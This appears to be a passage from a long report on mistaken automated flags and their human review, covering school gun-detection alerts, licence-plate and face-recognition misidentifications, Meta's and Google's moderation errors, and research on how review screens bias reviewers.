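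When an alert is cancelled, a dispatcher also has to tell officers who have already left. WMAR-2 News reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. The district can't call back a patrol car by cancelling its own alert. Police therefore need to assign someone to announce the cancellation by radio and repeat it until every car has acknowledged it, because the officer at the school gate may not have heard a message that was recorded as sent.

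Omnilert concludes that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but this goes too far because reviewers make mistakes and may have seen only one image. The Lawyers' Committee would instead require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This is sensible when they can be reached, but the principal said she had tried to contact the safety staff. A workable rule must also cover an evening when nobody answers. The principal could then still call the police, as long as she told them what she had seen herself and that she had been unable to confirm the alert. The dispatcher, with the cancellation on screen, could tell the officers that the alert had been canceled.

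### Reading the plate before stopping the car

A number-plate reader's alert is much easier to check than a gun detector's, because an officer behind the car can read the plate. San Francisco police had the chance to do this on the night of 30 March 2009, after a plate reader misread the plate of Denise Green, a 47-year-old driver for the city's transit system, and reported her Lexus as stolen. According to ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco*, her car was burgundy and the stolen vehicle was a grey truck.

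Police did not confirm the plate by eye or check it with dispatch before the stop, according to Midpage's *Denise Green v. City & County of San Francisco* (2014). Officers held Green at gunpoint, handcuffed her and made her kneel. Willamette Law Online's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014) reports up to six officers, while the ACLU counts four with guns. Courthouse News reports that an officer ran the complete plate number only after they had patted her down and searched her car, and found that nobody had reported the car stolen. By then they had detained her for up to 20 minutes.

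Green sued the city, its police department and the officers. The trial judge dismissed the case, finding that the police had made a "good faith, reasonable mistake" (quoted in Techdirt, *Another Bogus Hit From A License Plate Reader*, 2014). A federal appeals court reinstated it in May 2014. The court's opinion describes how Sergeant Ja Han Kim carried out the stop after the misreading (Sessions, *Denise Green v. City & County of San Francisco*, 2014). The court noted that nobody disputed that the readers sometimes produce false hits.

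Accounts of the ruling differ on how far it goes. Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules* reports that the judges said police should know not to stop a car on a license-plate reader's alert alone. ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* explains that the court left it to a jury to decide whether the police had violated Green's rights. The court also upheld the trial judge's refusal to rule in her favour without a trial. The decision therefore meant that the police could not end the case simply by pointing to the machine's error, but it did not establish that every unverified stop is illegal.

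Green's lawyer said that plate readers can be wrong as much as 8 per cent of the time. Even if that is right, the share of stolen-car alerts that are wrong may be different, because most misread plates don't match anything on the list. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a reader that misreads 8 per cent of plates, and one misreading in 1,000 matches a stolen vehicle. The reader will produce 8 false alerts. If 100 of the cars are stolen, it correctly identifies 92, and 8 per cent of its alerts are wrong. If only 10 are stolen, it identifies about 9, and nearly half of its alerts are wrong. An officer in an area with few stolen cars therefore has more reason to check an alert than the reader's general accuracy suggests.

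The officer should first compare every character on the car's plate with the alert, because the plate reader may have misread only one. The officer should then check the issuing state, since two American states can issue the same combination and a reader may record the characters without the state. The car's make, body type and colour should also match the record of the stolen vehicle. Finally, dispatch can confirm that the vehicle is still listed as stolen, which protects an owner who has recovered the car if the alert relies on an outdated record.

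Officers should check the plate before the make and colour, because the meaning of a different make or colour depends on whether the plate was read correctly. If the plate was misread, a burgundy car instead of a grey truck shows that the plate reader picked out the wrong vehicle. If every character and the state match, the same difference could mean that a thief has put stolen plates on another car, or it could be a clerical error. The officer then has a reason to investigate but doesn't yet know that the driver stole anything. An officer who can't read the plate can usually keep following until the car stops at a light or passes under a street lamp.

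### When the alert is about a face

An officer can compare a face with a photograph as quickly as one licence plate with another, but the face comparison is much weaker evidence. Face recognition software searches for people who look like someone on a watchlist, so any innocent person it flags is likely to resemble the wanted person. The officer may notice the same resemblance and mistake it for confirmation.

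Suppose one in five alerts from a camera at a railway station is correct. Officers who compare the two faces say "same person" in 95 per cent of correct alerts, but also in 80 per cent of wrong ones, because the software has selected lookalikes. An officer's agreement then raises the probability that the alert is correct from 20 per cent to only 23 per cent.

Features that the software didn't use are more informative than facial resemblance. If the record describes a man of 1.70 metres with a tattooed forearm, and the man at the station is 1.88 metres tall with bare, unmarked arms, the officer should let him go however similar the faces are. A difference of two or three centimetres would mean little, since people misreport their height and wear different shoes. Age, scars and a missing finger can also help. Officers should ideally note these features before looking at the watchlist photograph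 again, so that the resemblance is less likely to influence what they see.

Identity papers are harder to judge because wanted people sometimes carry false ones. An officer already convinced by the match may treat a valid driving licence as a good forgery, and a calm explanation as practised lying. The person then cannot clear himself, because the officer treats whatever he produces as further deception. The officer can avoid this by checking the licence number and photograph with the authority that issued it. If 95 per cent of innocent people and 10 per cent of wanted people could show a licence in another name that passed this check, a licence that passed would lower the probability that the alert was correct from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent.

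Many matches involve no immediate danger. If software links a face in last month's shop video to a name, the police have time to check where that person was on the day of the theft, using evidence such as a work rota or phone records, before they arrest anyone. A witness picking the same man out of a set of photographs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected him for looking like the thief. Before approving an arrest, supervisors could ask for one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the face. The written requests would also show how often officers had looked for such evidence.

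### When waiting could cost lives

The strongest reason to act on an unverified alert is how quickly a shooting can happen. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Two minutes of review would be a long delay if a gunman were already walking towards a cafeteria.

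Antioch also used Omnilert, but it did not detect the gun, which was not visible to the cameras running the software. Faster police action on alerts would not have helped, because there was no alert. The lack of an alert is therefore little evidence of safety. If a teacher reports a gun that the software hasn't flagged, police should respond as they would at a school without the software.

Undark reports that there is little to no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented real shootings. Baltimore County's schools and police showed a councilman examples in which they said Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement gives no details. The benefit of speed is therefore uncertain, though it could be large when someone displays a gun several minutes before using it.

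Under the rule from the benefits example, sending an officer requires a lower chance of a real gun than pointing a gun at someone does. Suppose that failing to respond to a real gunman is 1,000 times as bad as sending an officer for nothing. Sending one is then justified if the chance of a real gun is above about 1 in 1,000. An unreviewed alert, at just under 1 in 100, would meet that threshold, but the cancelled alert in the earlier example, at 1 in 2,000, would not. Holding innocent teenagers at gunpoint does far more harm than a wasted journey. If missing a gunman is only 20 times as bad as holding them at gunpoint, the chance of a real gun would need to be almost 5 per cent to justify pointing a gun, and the alert alone would not be enough. Someone who gives more weight to a missed gunman might send an officer even after a cancellation, but that officer could still begin by looking.

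Police could also set out while the reviewers are still checking the alert, which saves up to two minutes but leaves little time for a correction. At Kenwood the first officer arrived about two minutes after dispatch, so a car that left at 7:04 would have reached the school just as the reviewers were cancelling the alert. Officers who leave early should stop where they can see the area and wait for the result, unless they hear shots or see a gun. Engel claims that the county gets 12 false positives a day, and police could not send a car to each one without neglecting other calls.

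Several precautions take no extra time. A dispatcher can say "unconfirmed camera alert, possible gun" as quickly as "suspicious person with a weapon". While one officer drives, another can look at the picture, or the dispatcher can describe it over the radio. The dispatcher can also phone someone at the school who can see the students. At Kenwood, the coach would have known what he had given the students to eat. On arrival, officers can look at people's hands from behind cover before shouting orders.

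Police can also limit the stop to the person in the picture. The Lawyers' Committee argues that police need a separate reason to suspect each person they detain, and that standing near someone in an alert is not enough. At Kenwood the alert concerned an object in one boy's hand, but police detained his three friends too. Officers facing a possible gun may need to move bystanders out of danger, but they can tell bystanders to step away without handcuffing them.

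## Handling wrong flags and dismissed reports on online platforms

One wrong decision about a picture on an online platform can remove every copy that anyone posts, whereas a false gun alert brings officers to a single school. Platforms also make the opposite mistake when software closes a user's report of a threat or an intimate image before anyone has looked at it. Much of the detailed evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta answers questions from the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its decisions on individual posts, and the Board publishes most of the answers.

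### How a post reaches a reviewer

When someone uploads a picture, software can compare it with a matching bank, a collection of pictures that reviewers have already judged. The software turns each picture into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and looks for the same hash in the bank. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, put a warning screen over them or leave them alone. The software can check only new uploads, or also search posts already online.

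A bank of pictures can only match those that someone has already judged, so platforms use classifiers for new material and rely on users to report what the software misses. Meta generally ranks posts for its reviewers by how severe the suspected violation is, how likely it is, and how widely the post is spreading.

Meta told the Oversight Board that software may close a report if nobody has reviewed it within 48 hours and the technology has not detected a high likelihood of a violation (*Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, 2024). The only exception was for child sexual abuse material. A reported post can therefore stay up because too few reviewers were available to check it. Software can also close an appeal against a removal before anyone reads it, in which case the post is not restored.

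The table shows who reads a post under the practices that Meta described in these cases.

| What happens | Who reads the post |
|---|---|
| A picture matches one in a bank | Nobody reads this copy, although reviewers judged an earlier one |
| A user's report ranks high enough | A reviewer |
| A report waits 48 hours and the score is not high | Nobody |
| More users report the same post | Often nobody, because Meta groups the reports |
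| Somebody appeals | Sometimes a reviewer, sometimes nobody |

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because a reviewer had wrongly added the same picture to a bank of images associated with criminal organisations. By then the post had three views, and no user had reported it.

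The user appealed. Meta kept the post down but gave a different reason, incitement to violence, which it later admitted was also wrong. Other people who had posted the cartoon made 215 appeals, and 210 of those appeals (98 per cent) succeeded.

The 210 successful appeals did not stop the removals because each one restored only a single post. The picture stayed in the bank, so the software could keep deleting new copies. Similarly, cancelling one fine would not have prevented the next one for the Dutch resident whose new number plate was missing from the parking register.

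Meta had safeguards against this. It told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before a picture enters a bank of this type, so if the rule applied to the cartoon, two people made the same mistake. Software also checked for banked pictures with many successful appeals, and it alerted Meta's engineers to the cartoon around the time the user's post came down. A month later the cartoon was still in the bank. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people who could review the entry.

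Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the related penalties only after the Board took up the case. It did not let the Board publish the total number of removals because, it said, the number would not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. It is therefore unknown how many people had the cartoon removed and never appealed.

### How many successful appeals should stop a bank

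Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams were using and more would adopt. The circuit breaker pauses action on a picture after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. The reply doesn't give the thresholds, but a rough calculation suggests that they can be very small.

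Suppose that 2 per cent of the pictures in a bank are there by mistake. When users appeal the removal of a copy, reviewers restore it 95 per cent of the time if the picture is harmless and 10 per cent of the time if it breaks the rules. A successful appeal is then 9.5 times as likely for a harmless picture. One success raises the probability that the entry is a mistake from 2 to 16 per cent, two raise it to 65 per cent and three to 95 per cent. A failed appeal after those three would lower it to 49 per cent, so the ratio of successes to failures matters as well as the number of successes. On these assumptions, Meta had ample reason to suspect the cartoon's entry long before the 215th appeal.

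The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently. If they all follow the same mistaken guideline, ten failed appeals may provide little more evidence than one.

Appeals can also succeed when an entry in an image bank is correct. Suppose the bank contains the logo of an armed group, and newspapers keep posting it with reports on the group's crimes. Their appeals should succeed because of the text around the picture. The platform should keep the logo in the bank but send each match to a reviewer, who can read the caption, instead of deleting every copy automatically.

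How quickly a platform should pause an entry also depends on what the bank contains. A cartoon does little harm if it stays online for a day while somebody checks it. If the entry is a suspected picture of child abuse, the platform should keep blocking copies during the check, which is a reason to do the check within hours.

Meta said that it could identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours in some established banks, but it did not commit to one deadline for all banks. It also declined to publish the share of wrong entries for each policy, because a later step may correct an error and the figures could confuse people. In the cartoon's case, later steps corrected 210 posts but did not remove the cause of the errors.

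### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms and journalists often judge a moderation system by the share of appeals that succeed, but this can differ from the system's error rate even in a case as simple as the cartoon. Every removal of the cartoon was wrong, so the error rate was 100 per cent, but 98 per cent of appeals succeeded because reviewers wrongly rejected five.

The share of appealed removals that a platform reverses is usually much higher than the share of all its removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 broke no rule. Users appeal the removal of 300 of those 1,000 posts and of 200 posts that did break a rule. Reviewers restore 270 of the 300 and, by mistake, 10 of the 200. The platform has reversed 280 of 500 appealed decisions, or 56 per cent, although only 10 per cent of its removals were wrong.

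Now suppose the platform runs short of staff and closes 300 of the 500 appeals unread. If reviewers restore posts at the same rate as before in the remaining 200, they restore 112, and the reversal rate across all 500 appeals falls to 22 per cent. A company could present this as improved accuracy, even though the removals are as bad as before and fewer people get their posts back.

To learn how often it is wrong, a platform has to check a random sample of removals nobody appealed and a sample of reports it closed.

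### Fifteen complaints about one post

In the earlier hypothetical about the man with the shovel, nobody read the eleven reports. A real case from Poland came close to this. In April 2023 a Facebook user posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". The user's profile included the sentence "I am a transphobe". According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, eleven people submitted a total of twelve reports about the post.

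Software closed ten of the twelve reports. Reviewers read the other two, which both cited the rule on suicide and self-injury, and found no violation. Three users then appealed. A reviewer read one appeal and agreed with the earlier decision, and software closed the other two. In total, people read three of the fifteen reports and appeals, and no one read any of those about hate speech.

Meta closed the first hate speech report without anyone reading it, because the post had low scores for severity and virality (how many people had viewed it). It then grouped the later hate speech reports with the first, a practice it calls deduplication. This saves reviewers from judging the same post eleven times, and the Board accepted it as reasonable. But in this case, Meta closed the later reports to match a decision that no person had made.

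A low virality score is also a poor reason to ignore some kinds of harm. Suppose a platform ranks posts by multiplying the probability of a violation, its severity and the number of views. An insult with a 60 per cent probability, a severity of 1 and 50,000 views gets 30,000 points. The threat about the shovel, with a 10 per cent probability, a severity of 100 and 40 views, gets 400. The insult ranks far higher, although the neighbour is in danger if even one of the 40 viewers acts on the threat. Multiplying by views makes sense for a false health tip, which does more harm the more people believe it, but a threat can do its full harm even if only one person sees it.

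Reading more reports would not have been enough in the Polish case, because all three people who read one reached the wrong answer. Meta first explained that these reviewers had strictly applied its internal guidelines, which treated an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea rather than on people. It later reasoned that the post referred to people, because an idea cannot hang itself. The reviewers may have just followed their instructions, like the staff in Michigan who averaged wages. The Oversight Board thought the post broke the existing rules, and it also asked Meta to change the guidance. Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People* confirms that the company left the post up in error.

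### Two fake pictures, two opposite results

The Board's decision on explicit AI images compares two pictures that the same system handled in opposite ways. Each showed a nude woman made to look like a real public figure, one from India and the other from the United States.

A user reported the Indian picture on Instagram as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so software closed it. The user appealed, and software closed the appeal too. The picture stayed up until the Board chose the case. The American picture was already in a matching bank because Meta's specialists had judged an identical one, so software removed the new copy. The person who posted it appealed, and software closed that appeal as well.

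Automatic closure thus left up a post that should have been removed and upheld a correct removal. Nobody read the appeal in either case. The results differed because Meta had banked the American picture but not the Indian one. Meta said that media reports had shown the American picture was spreading, but that it had no such reports about the Indian one. It also said that it limits banking because of the risk of removing too much. It banked the Indian picture after the Oversight Board asked why it hadn't.

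Media coverage is a bad test for this kind of harm, though Meta's caution about banks is understandable after what happened to the Colombian cartoon. A student whose classmates share a fake nude of her will not see it reported in the news, and she may have to find and report every copy herself. The Board also worried that 48 hours is too long to wait for a review of such pictures, even if the report is not then closed automatically. It considered exempting these reports from automatic closure but said it knew too little about Meta's wider use of the practice to recommend a rule.

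A more recent case suggests that serious reports still go unread. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures with a bullseye over a journalist's face. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. Someone without such contacts would have depended on the ordinary review queue. After a first internal review, Meta removed a post that insulted her. It did not identify the threats and close the account until a second review.

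### When the penalty is the whole account

Closing an account needs stronger evidence than removing a post, because it can take away someone's contacts, business and family photographs rather than one picture or sentence. In 2021, two fathers in the United States lost their Google accounts. A human check did not prevent the closures, and Google did not reverse them after the police cleared the men.

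The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of Mark, a San Francisco father whose son had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. Mark's phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier for previously unknown abuse images flagged them. A Google moderator would then have looked at the photographs before the company closed his account and reported him.

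The moderator could see the picture but probably not the reason for it. Mark explained the reason when he appealed, but Google rejected the appeal within days. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark appealed again with the police report and failed. The other father, in Houston, showed a detective his messages to the pediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him too. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that, according to the Times journalist, neither man ever got his account back.

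Google defended its decision by saying that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that a later search of the account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this was probably a family scene that he had filmed one morning. The missing redness was weak evidence, because Mark had described a swelling. The video could have been stronger evidence, but the police had access to everything in the account and still found no crime. A company may set stricter rules than the criminal law, but it should be able to say which rule a parent has broken by sending a doctor the picture that the doctor's office requested.

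Closing the account also made it harder to clear him. His phone service ran through Google, so he lost his number along with his email address, and the investigator could not reach him. A platform that suspends an account during an investigation should therefore leave the owner at least one way to receive messages.

Google now says that a person reviews all newly identified abuse material before the company acts on it, and that it may look at the surrounding content and choose a milder measure, such as a warning. It reviews up to two appeals and closes any later ones. Google also promised in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* to let users submit more context. The two-appeal limit could still shut out good evidence, because a frightened parent could easily use both appeals in the first week, and Mark received the letter from the police about ten months after the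 flag.

BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that in 2025 tens of thousands of users said Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition. A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the account at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

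Meta told Social Media Today that a technical error had affected some Facebook Groups and that it had resolved the problem. According to The Free Press Journal's *Facebook Groups Face Sudden Mysterious Mass Bans; Meta Cites ‘Technical Error’*, the software reportedly flagged a bird photography group for nudity and a Pokémon group for dangerous organisations. Meta denied a wider problem with Facebook or Instagram accounts, but it often lifted bans when the BBC raised them.

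These complaints can't show how many bans were wrong. Some petition signers may have broken the rules, and reporters tend to pick the clearest injustices. Users' explanation, that AI was both making the decisions and handling the appeals, is unconfirmed, and a human apparently did check Ryan's ban. His second ban could mean that whatever set off the first one was still there after the apology.

By June 2026, the Oversight Board had received more than 750 usable public comments on its first case about a banned account, many from people who said they could not appeal a ban or had never learned the reason for it. The Board asked platforms to give detailed reasons, including the part automation played, to let people explain themselves in writing, and to prioritize human review in borderline cases.

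It has also become easier to meet some of the grounds for a ban by accident. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, notes that Meta changed its rules that July so that people can lose their whole account for liking or saving child abuse content. This could catch offenders who never post anything. But a like can be unintentional, so a reviewer ought to know how many there were.

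### What automation does better

The case for automation is strongest for images that people have already judged. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse images in the United States, received 29.3 million reports in 2021, according to The New York Times. That is about 80,000 a day, so if its 40 analysts had to read them all, each would have about 14 seconds per report in an eight-hour shift. Most reports concern images already in circulation, so the analysts can concentrate on children nobody has identified yet.

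Matching against a bank can also block an intimate image during upload, before anyone sees it, whereas a reviewer acts after other people have seen it. And once one reviewer has judged an abusive video, matching can save colleagues from watching the next thousand copies.

Classifiers can flag images that aren't in a bank of known abuse material, so they may lead police to a child whose abuse nobody has noticed. The same ability led Google's tool to flag two innocent fathers. Their experience is a reason to handle flags better, but it doesn't show that Google should stop looking for new victims.

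Volume is a weaker argument for leaving people out of the decision to close an account. The Wire (2026) reports that, by Meta's figures, a year of worldwide enforcement against child exploitation covered 36 million pieces of content and 4 million accounts. Spending ten minutes on each account would take about 420 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. The real number would be higher because the work involves many languages and reviewers need breaks from such material, but criminals create many accounts in bulk and would never contest their closure. A company of Meta's size could plausibly have a person examine every established account before closing it permanently, and suspend it in the meantime if there is a danger to a child.

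### Which reports a person should read

A platform that can't read every report should decide in advance which kinds its software may never close. These should include reports of threats against a particular person, intimate images and encouragement to suicide, because the harm is severe and hard to undo. When one of these reports has waited too long, the software should move it up the queue.

Grouping reports is sensible as long as somebody has read one of them. A reviewer should look at a new report separately if it alleges a different violation or adds a fact, for example that the address in the post is real. Under this rule, a reviewer would have seen the hate speech complaint in the Polish case, and might also have seen the line in the user's profile.

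The number of complaints is also informative, especially relative to the number of views. It is unusual for eleven people to complain about a post with fewer than 50 reactions. However, political groups and fan clubs can organise hundreds of reports against somebody they dislike, so a high count should prompt a person to read the post and never lead directly to its removal.

Users may learn that a person always reads reports marked "threat" and mark every report that way. A platform can respond by giving lower priority to reports from people whose past reports have repeatedly been baseless. It should not lower the priority of a user's first report, since a victim may only ever make one.

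The remaining reports can go through the ranking, and software will close some of them unread. The platform needs to have reviewers check a random sample of these to estimate how many real violations it is missing. If it closes 70,000 reports a day and reviewers find real violations in 10 of a random 500, it is closing about 1,400 valid reports a day. Managers need that estimate to judge whether to hire more reviewers or change the ranking, because a count of closed reports doesn't show how many were valid.

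### Correcting the bank and every copy

A successful appeal against a bank match should start a wider correction, in roughly this order.

1. Restore the post. Once a few appeals over the same picture have succeeded, pause its automatic removal, except in banks where a short gap could seriously harm someone.

2. Ask a reviewer who did not make the original entry to judge the picture apart from its captions. If the answer depends on the caption, change the setting so that matches go to a person.

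3. If the picture is harmless, take it out of the bank and look for slightly altered versions. Meta can also move it to an "ignore" bank, which stops other systems from removing it again.

4. Check whether the entry has spread. Meta takes part in a database that companies share to detect terrorist content, and CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, found it unclear whether the company keeps this separate from its own bank. If an entry has reached a shared database, other platforms need the correction as well.

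5. Restore every copy that the entry removed, including those whose owners never appealed.

6. Cancel the penalties and recalculate what followed from them. Meta closes accounts that collect enough strikes, and strikes last for a year. A wrong strike from March could therefore help to close an account in November, long after the post is back.

7. Tell the affected users what happened, and find out whether the mistake came from a person or from the matching software. Meta said that some of its teams were building a tool to distinguish between the two.

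A reviewer who confirms a report that a picture is a fake nude of a real woman should propose it for the bank the same day, so that the woman doesn't have to report the next copy herself. Meta held back from banking the Indian picture partly because a mistaken entry can do so much damage. If it could correct a wrong entry after three successful appeals instead of 210, mistakes would do less damage and it could bank such pictures more readily.

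## Designing the review so that contrary evidence is seen and weighed

A reviewer has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it, whether it is a harmless picture in an image bank, a wrong fine or a mistaken fraud flag. Whether they notice depends partly on which evidence the screen displays, the order in which it appears, and how much work each answer takes. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly on volunteers who compared faces, judged invented crimes or picked out ingredients in photographs of meals. These experiments can help identify designs worth trying, but they can't show how many wrong fines an agency would prevent.

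### The evidence on the first screen

People are more likely to check a recommendation when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong recommendations only if checking took less effort than solving the task alone. The same is probably true of raw evidence. Suppose a claimant's wage records and benefit payments are in separate programs. If one screen shows both week by week, a benefits officer can see at once that the claimant's wages stopped before the benefits began.

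A single overall score hides such details. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes an experiment by Kupfer et al. (2023) in which 93 people assessed job candidates on a computerised dashboard. They did better when the dashboard rated candidates on several factors than when it gave one overall score. A fraud screen could likewise display "identity confirmed, address confirmed, wages don't match" instead of "high risk".

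More evidence takes longer to review. If Queensland's reviewers spent two extra seconds looking at another frame in each of their 2.7 million assessments, they would need 1,500 more hours a year. A wider picture also shows passengers, so an agency might blur their faces but leave everything around the driver's hands visible.

### Judging before seeing the score

The first information people receive tends to pull their later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured this by asking 376 volunteers whether pairs of similar faces belonged to the same person. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from either a computer or another human. Each pair had the right label for about half of these volunteers and the wrong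 one for the rest.

When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers who saw no label wrongly answered "same" 19 per cent of the time. The "different" label lowered this to 17 per cent, and the "same" label raised it to 25 per cent. The labels changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same", but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart, so a label can mislead even a reviewer who studies the photograph closely. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the computer's answer had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare.

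One remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements about three invented crimes. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its first two ratings agreed with the witnesses and its third contradicted them. One group saw each rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group judged before seeing the rating. On the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the wrong rating first.

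Most of this advantage disappeared at the next step. When the people who had made their own judgement first were shown the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer, against 34 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The wrong rating mainly made people unsure of something the witnesses had made fairly clear. Across both groups, 25 of the 150 people adopted the rating and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen the middle option, a medium probability of guilt.

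A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. People's first judgements were closer to the evidence when they hadn't seen a wrong rating, but at the confirm-or-change step only about 30 per cent of each group was right on all three cases the system got wrong.

Other studies of judging first are more favourable. Agudo and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2019), whose participants estimated the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who gave their own estimate before seeing the software's and could then revise it were the most accurate. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people compared faces, recorded an answer and then saw the decision of a system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Their overall accuracy rose from 65 to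 79 per cent. But on the pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its initial level, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

Hua and colleagues' participants also recorded how sure they were. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer in 30 per cent of cases where it was right and 33 per cent where it was wrong. When they felt certain, they switched in about 7 per cent of cases either way. These shares include cases where they already agreed with the system. Participants seem to have switched because they doubted themselves, with little sense of when the system was mistaken. By the time they could switch, the faces had disappeared from the screen, so nobody could look again. A review screen should keep the photograph visible throughout, and a reviewer who is only guessing should be able to answer "can't tell" before seeing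 the software's answer.

Judging first can lead to the opposite error, in which reviewers reject correct flags. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 63 per cent of the people who saw the ratings first were right on both cases where the system was right, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged first. Their second experiment found no such difference. People may also cling to their first answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) report in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

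Hiding the score achieves less in an enforcement queue than it did in these experiments, because the software has flagged every case in the queue. The reviewer knows that it detected a phone even if the screen doesn't say so, so she is in much the same position as the volunteers who read "same person". The operator can only hide this by mixing in pictures that the software did not flag. If these make up a quarter of the queue, reviewers have a third more pictures to check. In Victoria, where the software deletes unflagged images, the operator would also have to keep some of them.

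### Forcing the reviewer to think

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

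| Participants who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | AI advice with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| In meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The designs may also have made people less accurate when the advice was correct. The overall figures imply that people were then right about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing design and 72 per cent without one. The difference could be due to chance, but in enforcement it would mean that reviewers reject some correct flags.

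Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a review screen works. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, which makes the slowest harder to justify. A 30-second wait on each of Queensland's 2.7 million assessments would take 22,500 hours a year, the work of about 14 full-time reviewers.

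It is unclear how far the result extends beyond photographs of meals. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The designs did worst among people who take little pleasure in mental effort (a low "need for cognition"). Buçinca and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Their designs helped both groups find the ingredient, but only people with a high need for cognition improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the replacement.

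### A number, a category or the grounds for the flag

If the screen eventually has to tell the reviewer about the flag, a category can suggest far more certainty than the software has. Prison officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the inmates it classifies as high risk reoffend. The software does not display this reoffending rate. An inmate who does not reoffend was not necessarily misclassified, because a risk well under 50 per cent can still be high compared with other people's. But an official who reads "high risk" could easily imagine a probability above 18 per cent.

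Numbers help if they describe how often the system is wrong. In Kupfer's experiment, people chose suitable candidates more often after learning about the software's error rates and biases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the percentage of wrong recommendations in a medical task, worded as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error worked better. For the invented phone camera in the first section, the screen could show that 49 of the last 67 flags were wrong. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to look for a wallet, but may also become too quick to see one.

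Showing reviewers a separate confidence figure for each case has less support. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a percentage whenever the simulated AI was unsure, and these people did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Since a score may not be a probability, an agency loses little by leaving it off the reviewer's screen. The agency can still use the score in other ways, such as sending weak cases to more experienced staff.

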